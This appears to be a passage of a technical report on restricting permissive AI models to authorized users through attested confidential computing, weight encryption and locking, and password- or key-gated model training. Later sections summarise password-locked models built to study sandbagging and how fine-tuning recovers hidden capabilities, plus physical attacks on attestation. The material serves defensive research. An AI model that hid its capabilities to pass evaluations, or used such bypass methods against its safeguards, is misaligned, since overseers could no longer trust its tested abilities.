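NVIDIA applied similar ideas to servers in customers' own buildings in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, an architecture it last updated in June 2026. The model provider builds the image, encrypts the weights and decides which measurements to accept. A platform operator supplies the server and starts the virtual machine but can't log in to it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version in which Fortanix, a security company, provides the attestation and key services.

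NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party may access. The operator keeps the machine running and can switch it off at any time, but should never have the model's key, the unencrypted weights or the contents of the TEE's memory. If the protection holds, the security firm's administrator can only send prompts and is no longer a weight-holding adversary, even though the weights are in a server a few meters from her desk. If the provider's safety classifier is part of the attested image, she can't usefully remove it, because removing it changes the measurement and the model stays encrypted.

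NVIDIA's flow stores the model's key in a key service on the customer's premises, which poses a risk for a permissive model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the key service, anyone other than the model owner who controls it could technically decrypt the weights. NVIDIA assigns key release to a separate authority and lists a compromised administrator there among the threats it does not cover. The security firm should therefore not be its own key-release authority.

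According to NVIDIA, the design also keeps customers' inputs and outputs hidden from the model provider. That privacy would attract a hospital, but it prevents the traffic monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic use to look for misuse after they have approved an account.

The provider can still withdraw the model by disabling its key, and NVIDIA's tests require that decryption fail when the machine next starts. This may be slower than closing an account because attestation typically happens only once, at startup. A model already running might continue until the next restart unless the image makes it request the key again.

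### Measured costs

Confidential computing slows a model down because data must be encrypted whenever it moves between protected areas. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a workload moves data between those areas, and published measurements differ widely.

The most detailed performance measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. NVIDIA measured its own B300. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith, tested two smaller models for Mozilla's Anonym. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), by Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and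 IBM Research, studied a single H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory.

| Measured by | Hardware and work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, software as supplied | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300, answering requests | 1.0–7.5% |
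| Wang and colleagues | H100, answering requests at a fixed rate | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, swapping models | 31–41% |

The last two rows convert the published figures to a common basis. Wang and colleagues give gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, protected speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also use the protected speed as their baseline, and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection. In the Anonym tests, protection also made the first word of an answer take 21.8% longer to arrive from one model and 27.8% longer from the other.

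Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the commands that start each piece of work on the GPU. One command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, protection made each step take only 1.04 times as long. This explains how the same hardware can lose 1% or 40% of its performance, and suggests that much of the slowdown in ordinary software is avoidable.

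NVIDIA has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, and Confidential.ai, judging by its name, seems to have one too. The 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises is near the best of its own results. But the two sets of Blackwell measurements roughly agree, and a firm that keeps one model loaded all day would avoid the large slowdown from swapping models. For such a firm, losing a few percent of speed is probably a smaller burden than getting every software update approved.

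### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report is good evidence that a particular genuine device started a particular set of software, but it doesn't identify the person at the keyboard. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a separate layer that authenticates callers before their requests reach the protected machine. The dishonest employee from the earlier example would still pass attestation, since every measurement matches.

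The attestation report doesn't include the purpose or target of the work either. The hash of the model server is the same whether a tester types the right network address or the wrong one. Even the machine's location is uncertain, because the signature identifies the server but not the room it is in.

A matching measurement shows only that the machine started the listed version of the software, which may itself contain mistakes. NVIDIA names vulnerable code inside the TEE as a threat its design doesn't cover. A startup report can also become outdated if something changes the software while it runs. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore separates evidence about the platform and software image from evidence about behavior at run time. Collecting run-time evidence repeatedly would catch some later changes, but a dishonest request to unchanged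 software would still look normal.

### Rules inside the attested software

A provider can narrow these gaps by putting rules into the software that the machine measures. In the invented example, that software includes the network rules. Suppose they let the model connect only to the client's test network. If an administrator adds her former employer's address, the hash is no longer 2d90, and the server gets no key the next time it starts.

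NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* recommends a similar restriction for security reasons. The protected machine should accept requests from an approved gateway, connect to the attestation and key services and a few other approved destinations, and have no broad internet access. A customer running a permissive model could change these limits in a firewall it manages, but would need the provider's approval to change them in the measured image. NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers, includes the runtime policy in the attestation evidence.

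If the image includes a new list for each client, the provider would have to accept a new measurement for each job. The provider could ask to see the client's written permission first, which would tie the machine check to the purpose and target of the work, but that would be a lot of paperwork for a firm with three new clients a week. A compromise would be to keep the list in a separate file that the image accepts only if the provider has signed it, though someone would still have to read the permissions.

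An allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) doesn't stop an employee from copying attack code out of the session. Any mistake in the paperwork, such as a wrong address from the client, also ends up in the allowlist.

Mandatory logging helps with the dishonest employee. The image could record every request and answer and send the record to a supervisor whom she doesn't control. The provider would have to depart from NVIDIA's architecture, because NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for records of attestation and key release that leave out prompts and responses. The image should also stop answering when it can't deliver the log, since the operator could otherwise disconnect the network and work unobserved. The supervisor still has to read the logs, and might miss a session against the wrong company among hundreds of pages of similar commands.

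### Physical access to the server

*TEE.fail*, a 2025 paper from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that an attacker with cheap equipment and physical access to a server can undermine attestation on current Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks like this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a mitigation. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks. Cohere, which develops language models, treats attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk in its *Security Model*.

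Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defense, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) are supposed to withstand. The chipmakers have been consistent, but excluding physical attacks leaves a serious gap for the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels require a TEE with protections against physical attack.

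Physical security at a provider's data center can supply much of the protection that attestation lacks. The provider or its cloud partner chooses the few people who can reach the servers, and cameras record their visits. Insiders remain a danger. SecurityWeek, reporting on related research, mentions rogue cloud employees, data center technicians and tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Attestation is still useful there because it protects the weights from network intruders and from administrators with ordinary software tools.

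When a model runs on a customer's premises, the people the binding should restrain may control the server room and have unlimited time alone with the machine. Attestation would still stop a curious administrator who uses only software, or a burglar who takes only the encrypted disks, but it gives the provider little assurance against a customer who is determined to obtain the weights and willing to open the server. The provider could require an independent company to control the server room, or keep its most permissive models in guarded data centers and deliver only less dangerous ones to customers.

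Hardware announced for 2026 mainly extends protection to more of the system. Rubin encrypts traffic across a rack, and Intel (2026) promotes its TDX Connect feature as part of end-to-end protection for AI workloads. These changes should make attacks through software and network links harder. But NVIDIA's threat model of June 2026 still excludes physical attack, so for now providers that need protection from it have to rely on locks, guards and their choice of customers.

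## Encrypting and locking the weights

Attestation and key release determine which machine gets the key to a model. People use "weight encryption" for three measures, which protect the model to different degrees. A provider can encrypt the stored files, hide the weights while a machine computes with them, or alter the weights so that the model is useless until a key restores them.

| Measure | Whom it stops | When the protection ends |
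|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored files | Someone who copies the files from a disk, a backup or a network connection | When a machine decrypts the weights to run the model |
| Protecting weights during computation | Someone who controls the machine while the model runs | When someone breaks into the protected area or works out the disguise |
| Altering weights so that a key restores them | Someone who has the altered copy but not the key | When the key's values are back in place, in memory that an outsider can read |

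Encrypting stored files is the most mature of these measures. Nobody can feasibly guess a modern 256-bit key, so a burglar who takes the security firm's disks gets nothing useful from them unless the key is there too. The protection lapses when the model runs, because an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights to multiply inputs by them. Any copy that someone forgot to encrypt is also exposed, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights. For dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of pre-training, so that even the owner can't read them directly.

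### A layer with its rows out of order

A small example shows how a key can protect weights in the other two ways. A layer of a neural network is largely a table of weights. To get the layer's output, the processor multiplies each row by the input in the same position and adds up the results. This invented layer has three inputs and two outputs, and its owner has put the rows in a secret order:

| Row | Original weights | Locked file |
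|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 5, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 5, −1 | 0, 3 |

The key is the list 3, 1, 2, which gives each locked row's original position. For the inputs 1, 2 and 0, the original layer produces

1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) + 0 × (5, −1) = (2, 7).

The locked file produces (9, 1) from the same inputs, which is wrong.

Someone with the key can put the rows back. The layer then works normally, and anyone who can read the machine's memory can copy it. Alternatively, the key holder can leave the rows alone and rearrange the inputs to match them. The inputs become 0, 1 and 2, and the locked file produces

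0 × (5, −1) + 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7).

The answer is now correct, although the processor never had the rows in their original order.

An attacker could try all six possible orders of three rows, but not the more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders of a thousand. Shuffling the rows still leaves every number readable, so serious designs also have to hide the values.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

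A full TEE decrypts the weights and computes with them in readable form, keeping the entire calculation in protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get the weights into a GPU that has its own TEE. The GPU can decrypt them itself, so the main processor handles only encrypted data. Or the main processor can decrypt them in its own TEE and encrypt them again for the GPU, so readable weights exist in two places that both need protection.

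The overhead is low enough for everyday use. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput for language models on H100 GPUs in confidential-computing mode, and the slowdown shrank as the GPU processed more work at a time. Asad and Grunseid found that protection did not affect the B200's energy use or usable memory.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

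Homomorphic encryption would let a machine run a model without decrypting its weights. The machine can add or multiply encrypted numbers and get the encrypted sum or product. It never needs the key, so its operator can't steal readable weights from memory.

This method requires a lot of computation and memory for language models. The usual scheme, CKKS, can't directly compute functions such as exponentials or square roots, so programmers approximate them with many additions and multiplications. Each encrypted number also supports only a limited number of successive multiplications before it needs a slow refresh called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory requirement for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 112 terabytes before compression, which reduces it more than a hundredfold. The unencrypted weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

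Running language models under homomorphic encryption has quickly become faster. In 2024, *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* reported that the encryption made a language model nearly a million times slower. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) reported processing a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens.

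Those times cover only reading the prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token for the similar-sized Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs, and *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on a single A100. At 33 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take two and three-quarter hours. The largest models are also far bigger, with hundreds of billions of weights or more.

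Besides speed, another obstacle is that most of this research protects the user's prompt and leaves the weights readable. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the server holds the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights. The provider of a permissive model needs nearly the opposite, because under this arrangement a thief could still copy the weights and the provider couldn't screen the requests.

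The provider could encrypt the weights instead of the prompts, so that the security firm's server could run the model without ever holding a readable weight. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats the choice between the two as affecting only latency. But the answers would also be encrypted, and the provider would have to decrypt every one, because the key that decrypts the answers would also decrypt the weights and so couldn't be given to the firm. This would be a very strong binding, but running the model this way is too slow to be practical.

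### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

Many laptops and phones have a small TEE but no confidential GPU. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for these devices in which an ordinary GPU does nearly all the computation on disguised weights. After attestation, the TEE decrypts the model, disguises it and sends it to the GPU. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the entire model, and the TEE removes the disguise from the result. The GPU and the TEE exchange data only twice per request, however large the model is.

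The disguise extends the idea of rearranging inputs to match the rows. Let *X* be a layer's input and *W* its weights, and let *P*, *Q* and *S* be secret random matrices that have inverses. The GPU receives *PXQ* and *Q*⁻¹*WS*, and multiplies them:

(*PXQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*WS*) = *P*(*XW*)*S*.

*Q* cancels out, as the secret order did in the small example. The GPU now has the correct result, *XW*, hidden between *P* and *S*. Amulet disguises the next layer's weights to match, so the calculation can continue without the TEE.

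Some steps in a network don't fit this pattern. A common one replaces every negative number with zero, which gives the wrong result if the numbers have been mixed together. For these steps, Amulet switches to a disguise that pads and shuffles the numbers. It then applies the step and switches back. Each switch requires extra matrix multiplications, which account for much of the slowdown.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics card. Requests took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the same GPU without protection, with a ratio of about 2.9 for the GPT-2 family of language models and up to 4.8 for some image models. Running a model entirely inside the laptop's TEE took eight to nine times as long as Amulet, and the language models didn't fit there. Amulet also needs more storage, with the largest image model growing from 223 to 677 megabytes. The TEE also has to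 generate new random masks for each request. This took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, but the TEE can do it in advance while the device is idle.

The paper includes a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, provided that the TEE is secure and the masks are truly random. Its experiments measure speed, accuracy and storage, and compare the statistics of the weights before and after the disguise. They don't include an attempt to recover the model.

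Such designs warrant caution. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that lightweight obfuscation has fundamental limits when the GPU is untrusted. The paper didn't test Amulet, so the result doesn't refute Amulet's proof, but several of the schemes it examined had appeared at leading conferences. It describes confidential GPUs as a way to reduce exposure where the hardware is available. For a permissive model, a provider would do better to rely on a full TEE, which is also faster, and treat obfuscation as an additional obstacle.

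### Weights that a key restores

A TEE can't protect a copy of the weights that has already left it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AdaLoc for protecting such copies. The copy that circulates lacks some of its most important values, so it should be useless.

In each layer, AdaLoc ranks the neurons (the network's computing units) by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and selects the top 5%. The key consists of the positions and values of these neurons' weights. The owner locks the model by setting those weights to zero, and an authorized user unlocks it by writing the values back. The zeros show where the missing values belong, so only the values need to stay secret.

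The key must meet two conditions. If *E* is the model's error on its task, then

*E*(locked) ≥ *M* and *E*(restored) ≤ *ε*,

where *M* is an error large enough to make the model useless and *ε* is a small tolerance. Large weights are a natural choice for the first condition, because they have the most influence on the output. The paper supports this with a mathematical bound. If locking removes a fraction *α* of the weights in each of *L* layers, the main term of the bound on the output's variance falls to at most (1 − *α*)ᴸ of its previous size. With 5% removed, that is 0.006 for 100 layers but 0.54 for 12. An output that varies half as much may still be informative, so for shallower networks the case for AdaLoc depends on the experiments.

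Earlier locks often failed after fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the network and can make the part outside the key useful without it. AdaLoc avoids this by training only the weights in the key and freezing the rest, so a copy without the key gains nothing from an update. Because the key's positions stay the same, the owner can send customers new key values instead of a whole new model. Training the key alone can achieve nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the key consists of large weights, which tend to change most during fine-tuning anyway. However, a former customer who kept the old key and the old model could still use that version after the owner updates the model.

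To test this, Wang, Ma and colleagues locked an image classifier that recognized handwritten digits, then adapted it to three other sets of pictures. They repeated the test with three earlier locking methods.

| Pictures | Random guessing | AdaLoc, with key | AdaLoc, without key | Earlier locks, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 10% | 92.60% | 10.01% | 81.71–90.29% |
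| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 10% | 91.26% | 10.00% | 80.07–93.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1% | 88.88% | 1.02% | 76.26–87.01% |

The researchers also gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the relevant data for retraining it. The attacker recovered at most 28.3%, 26.6% and 6.1% accuracy on the three sets, which is better than guessing but far below what authorized users get.

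Restoration was less complete for some text classifiers. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one model scored 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning but 66.2% when AdaLoc confined the training to the key, a difference an authorized user might notice.

All of these models sort inputs into categories. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test models that write text, and they suggest that a key might be less stable in those models because the capability is more spread out. They also left out attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc selects its key. In larger models, the key could be too big for secure memory. For a model with 8 billion weights, 5% is 400 million values, or about 800 megabytes, while the paper puts the secure memory on typical devices at around 10 megabytes. Without a TEE to hold the restored values, a customer who unlocks the model has a complete copy and can pass it on. The customer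 can also retrain it, unless the developer designed the weights to resist retraining.

### Why a lock does not control purpose

Even a perfect lock on the weights would leave part of the authorized setting unprotected. The argument has three premises:

1. A lock opens for anyone who meets its condition, such as holding a key or running an approved machine.
2. Once the lock is open, the model has the same weights for every request.
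3. People who meet the condition may have different purposes, and one person may have different purposes on different days.

Once a model is unlocked for an approved purpose, it can be used for other purposes too. The lock controls who can run the model, but the unlocked model is permissive toward anyone who uses it.

Encrypting or locking the weights does not stop an authorized user from misusing the model, and the employee who stays late to attack her former employer is the clearest case. The server unlocked the model that morning for a client's test, and it is still unlocked in the evening. A full TEE, Amulet and AdaLoc would all let the model answer her as it answered her colleagues. The provider could issue a key that expires when the client's contract ends, but she could still misuse the model until then.

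A lock is much more useful against a thief who takes the server. If the machine is off and the key is somewhere else, the thief has only encrypted files or a model with its most important values missing. Encrypting the files doesn't help if the weights are readable in ordinary memory when the thief reaches the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would still protect the weights, except against the physical attacks that chipmakers exclude from their guarantees.

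A more selective lock only partly answers the argument. *SECNEURON* (2025) describes encrypting neurons under different keys according to the tasks they matter for, so that a customer can decrypt only the parts needed for authorized tasks. This could keep the security firm's testers from using the model's virology capabilities. It wouldn't stop the employee, because attacking her former employer takes the same capabilities as testing a client's network, and her key unlocks them.

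Homomorphic encryption challenges the second premise more directly. If the provider had to decrypt each answer, the model would never be permanently unlocked, and the provider could withhold any answer that served the wrong purpose. But the provider would have to read the answers to control their purpose, and it can do that far more cheaply by running the model on its own machines.

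## Training a model to respond to a password or key

A developer can train a model to answer fully when a request contains a key and refuse when it doesn't, using the same weights in both cases. A decryption key, by contrast, unlocks a model for every request until someone locks it again. The key in the request is a trigger, a piece of text on which a trained behavior depends. Security researchers know this technique mainly from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly adds examples to a model's training data so that a secret phrase will later make the model misbehave. A developer who wants to control access trains the model to respond to such a phrase and gives the phrase only to authorized users.

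### One request with two answers

The training data pairs the same request with two different answers. Suppose a provider gives the security firm the key VELLUM‑48. Two of the training examples might be:

| Prompt | Answer to learn |
|---|---|
| VELLUM‑48 Which weaknesses should we test for on this login page? | A list of weaknesses, with a test for each |
| Which weaknesses should we test for on this login page? | A refusal |

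Let *x* be the request, *k* the key, *y* the full answer and *r* the refusal. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer, training adjusts the weights to make

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *k*, *x*) − log *p*(*r* | *x*)

as small as possible, on average, over all the examples. The first term is small when the model answers requests that have the key, and the second is small when it refuses requests that don't. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, use an objective of this two-part form.

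Suppose that before training, the model gives the full answer a probability of 0.2 with the key and the refusal a probability of 0.5 without it. Then *L* is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, *L* falls to 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. A model that ignored the key would give each response the same probability with or without it, so the probabilities of the full answer and the refusal could add up to at most 1. Its lowest possible *L* would be 1.39, with both probabilities at 0.5.

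A model must also be trained to reject wrong keys. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, tested a related lock that mixes a secret list of numbers into a network's internal calculations. When Yan trained an image classifier only on examples with the correct key, it scored 90.4% with that key and 90.1% with a wrong one. The network had learned to ignore the key, a failure Yan calls key absorption. Training the network to reject wrong keys separated correct keys from wrong ones much better.

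Su and colleagues put the key on 90% of their training examples and pair the other 10% with refusals. They leave out examples that have a good answer but no key, because these would teach the model to answer users who don't have the key.

### Where the gate sits

IdentityLock (Su and colleagues) and *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) train the model itself to recognize the key in the prompt. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) adds a step on the server that scrambles the model's internal state unless the request has the right key. *SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses the key to choose between adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In October 2026, Shaaban and Elmahallawy published *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, a similar design for a single organization.

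| Design | What it protects | Models tested | Stated adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Medical answers; facts about invented authors | Three Llama models, 7–13 billion weights | Someone who guesses keys |
| IdentityLock | A company's fine-tuned model | Six open models, 6–13 billion weights, and GPT‑4o mini | Someone with a leaked API key who doesn't know the wake words |
| K-OTG | General, coding and math help | Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | Someone who can send any prompt but lacks the server's secret |
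| SecureGate | Personal data in training text | Four models, 1–3 billion weights | A curious central server, curious partner organizations and outsiders |
| Key-gated routing | Personal data in training text | Five models, 1–8 billion weights | Someone who can send many prompts but has no key |

None of the five papers tests hacking skills or knowledge of weapons. IdentityLock protects a company's investment, and the two adapter designs protect people's privacy. SudoLM's medical test comes closest to a permissive model, because the model withholds expert advice from people without credentials. A lock that fails on one request in 50 may be good enough to discourage unpaid use of a commercial model, but it would be much less reassuring on a model that can help with dangerous viruses.

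### Keys in the prompt

SudoLM's key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. Liu and colleagues train on preferences instead of single answers. For each prompt they supply a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected one *y*₂, and minimize

−log σ(*β* log [*p*(*y*₁) / *p*₀(*y*₁)] − *β* log [*p*(*y*₂) / *p*₀(*y*₂)]).

Here *p*₀ is the probability the model gave before this training, *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a locked subject, *y*₁ is the full answer when the key is present and the refusal when the key is absent.

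The medical test used about 7,300 questions and answers from an online forum where patients consult doctors. With the key, GPT‑4 gave the Llama 3 version's answers a score of 92.5, slightly above the 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical fine-tuning. The Llama 3 version answered or refused as intended in 99.8% of cases. With the lock, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9.

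SudoLM did less well at guarding particular facts. Liu and colleagues taught three models about 200 authors invented by GPT‑4, then locked the facts about 20 of them. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 97 to 99 out of 100, but a model with no lock would have scored 95 because most of the test questions concerned the other 180 authors. The published figures imply that, without the key, the three models still answered roughly 1%, 11% and 17% of the 400 questions about locked authors.

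Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys on each model, and every model refused every time. Guessing a key at random is impractical anyway, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ keys of ten tokens. The test mainly shows that the models don't accept just any random string.

IdentityLock is meant to protect a model that a company has fine-tuned through a provider's service and reaches with an API key, which a disgruntled employee or an intruder might leak. Su and colleagues train the model to answer only when the prompt starts with wake words such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", so that a thief needs both the key and the wake words.

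GPT‑4o mini answered 98% of multiple-choice questions with the wake words and 1% without them, refusing the rest. In medical conversations, it answered 98.5% of the time with the wake words but still answered 19.5% of the time without them. The open models mostly stayed below 5% without the wake words, though one reached 14% on a Chinese exam. GPT‑4o mini's accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose from 70% with ordinary fine-tuning to 77% with wake-word training, while that of Mistral 7B, one of the open models, dropped from 51% to 36% on the same kind of questions. When the wake word came from the English dictionary, some of its synonyms also worked, a problem that made-up names mostly avoided.

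IdentityLock locks everything, so the model only has to detect whether the wake words are present. SudoLM's models must also classify whether a question belongs to the locked subject. That was fairly easy when the locked subject was medicine, but it would be much harder with a dual-use subject such as cybersecurity.

### A scramble on the server

K-OTG changes the last step before the model picks its next token. The model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which the output layer converts into a score for every possible token. Suppose the list is (4, 1, −2). The server's secret transform might move the last number to the front and then flip the signs of the first and third, which gives (2, 4, −1). With the correct key, the server reverses these steps and recovers (4, 1, −2). Without the key, the output layer works from the scrambled list and produces nonsense.

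The real transform also includes three reflections. The server draws a new transform for every request, so an attacker can't learn it by comparing answers. All of these operations preserve the lengths and angles in the data, so the server can undo them without losing anything.

Khan gave the model separate keys for general, coding and math requests. This is the share of requests for which Llama 3.2 gave a useful answer of the right kind:

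| Request | General key | Coding key | Math key |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 96% | 7% | 4% |
| Coding | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| Math | 3% | 8% | 95% |

This is close to least privilege, since each key unlocks mostly one kind of help. The evidence is limited, though, because Khan kept the whole evaluation under an hour and used only about 20 items in each quality test. The transform also cut tokens per second by about 40%, a slowdown Khan expects better-optimized code to reduce.

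In normal service, if a request has no key, the server immediately returns a block message without running the model. The protection comes from an ordinary check in the server's code, and the scramble and the special training only matter if that check fails. Khan describes the method as practical access control and does not claim it provides cryptographic secrecy. The method depends on a trusted service to handle the keys and requires that nobody can remove the transform from the server's software.

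### A key that chooses an adapter

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. If a layer has weights *W* and input *x*, its output becomes *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables of numbers than *W*. Several adapters therefore take little storage, and a server can switch between them for each request.

SecureGate is for organizations that want to improve a shared model without showing one another their data. Each organization trains two adapters. The first is trained on text with names and other personal details masked, and a central server combines it with the other organizations' masked-text adapters. The second is trained on the full text and stays with the organization. A small network called a gate uses the model's internal state at the position of the key in the prompt to select an adapter. The system then removes the key and generates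 the answer. Key-gated routing works similarly but without the sharing between organizations.

Both papers measure leakage with a guessing game. An attacker has a passage with a name missing and picks the candidate that the model considers most likely. With 50 candidates, random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. A high score means the model is revealing what it learned from the private text, so the score should be high with the key and low without it. SecureGate's headline result for a small Llama model is 25.2% with the key and 4.2% without, although the ten individual results behind the first figure average 29.1%. For key-gated routing, the scores on court documents were:

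| Model | With the key | Without a valid key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |

The scores without a key are still well above 2%. Shaaban and Elmahallawy attribute the remaining leakage to the masking rather than the gate, which chose the intended adapter every time in their tests.

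The October paper gives an unusually good argument that its gate is reliable. The key is a single token at the start of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the internal state at that position can't depend on anything that comes later. Whatever a user types after the first token, the gate receives the same input and selects the same adapter. To check the first token, Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in one model's vocabulary, and only the key selected the revealing adapter. They have not yet tested attackers who adapt their attempts over many turns.

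### The 2024 study of password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used a similar method for a different purpose, to study how well testers can bring out a model's hidden capabilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a test is misleading if the model can do more than it shows. The team needed models whose hidden capabilities it already knew, so it built password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't.

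For the coding task, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to write its best code when given the password and otherwise to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion weights. They built similar models for math, finding mistakes in code, multiple-choice questions and a toy task with simple functions. The datasets ranged from 3,726 code critiques to 15,439 multiple-choice questions. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

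Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each demonstration contains so little information. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. Performance on code critiques also never quite recovered fully.

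Restoring one capability often restored others. A model with locks on both coding and math regained much of both after training on just one of them, even when each subject had its own password. Separate passwords therefore don't isolate capabilities from one another. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore the locked ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from whether they are right, was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability when the locked model's answers were sometimes correct. When they almost never were, as in math, the model had too few successes to learn from. The researchers also locked some very small models from the start of training. Opening these took two to four times as many demonstrations as opening models locked afterwards, though still not many.

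The researchers were studying tests, not designing a safeguard, and they made no special effort to strengthen the locks. Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to small or careless examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked models with 70 billion weights for the UK AI Security Institute. Training on one correct demonstration of the relevant test restored full performance, while training on demonstrations from unlocked tasks did not. Prompting alone did not restore it reliably.

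Taylor and colleagues also ran a contest in which one team had to tell locked models from ordinary ones. The team classified only one of five correctly when it couldn't train the models, and two of five when it could. An outside inspector without the password may therefore not know what a locked model can do. The researchers caution that password locks may be easier to undo than other forms of hidden ability.

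*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that locked capabilities were largely recoverable in eleven models with up to 32 billion weights. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning recovered only part of two models' hidden capabilities, while other methods recovered more, so a poor result from fine-tuning doesn't prove that a lock is secure.

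### How well the locks hold

A text key works for anyone who has a copy. Unlike a hardware security key, a password in a prompt can end up in a log, a shared script or a message to a colleague. It may also be hard to change. SudoLM has one fixed key built into the model's behavior, and Liu and colleagues warn that a leak could let others misuse the locked knowledge. Key-gated routing makes a stolen key easier to replace because the owner retrains only the small gate, but the thief has full access until then.

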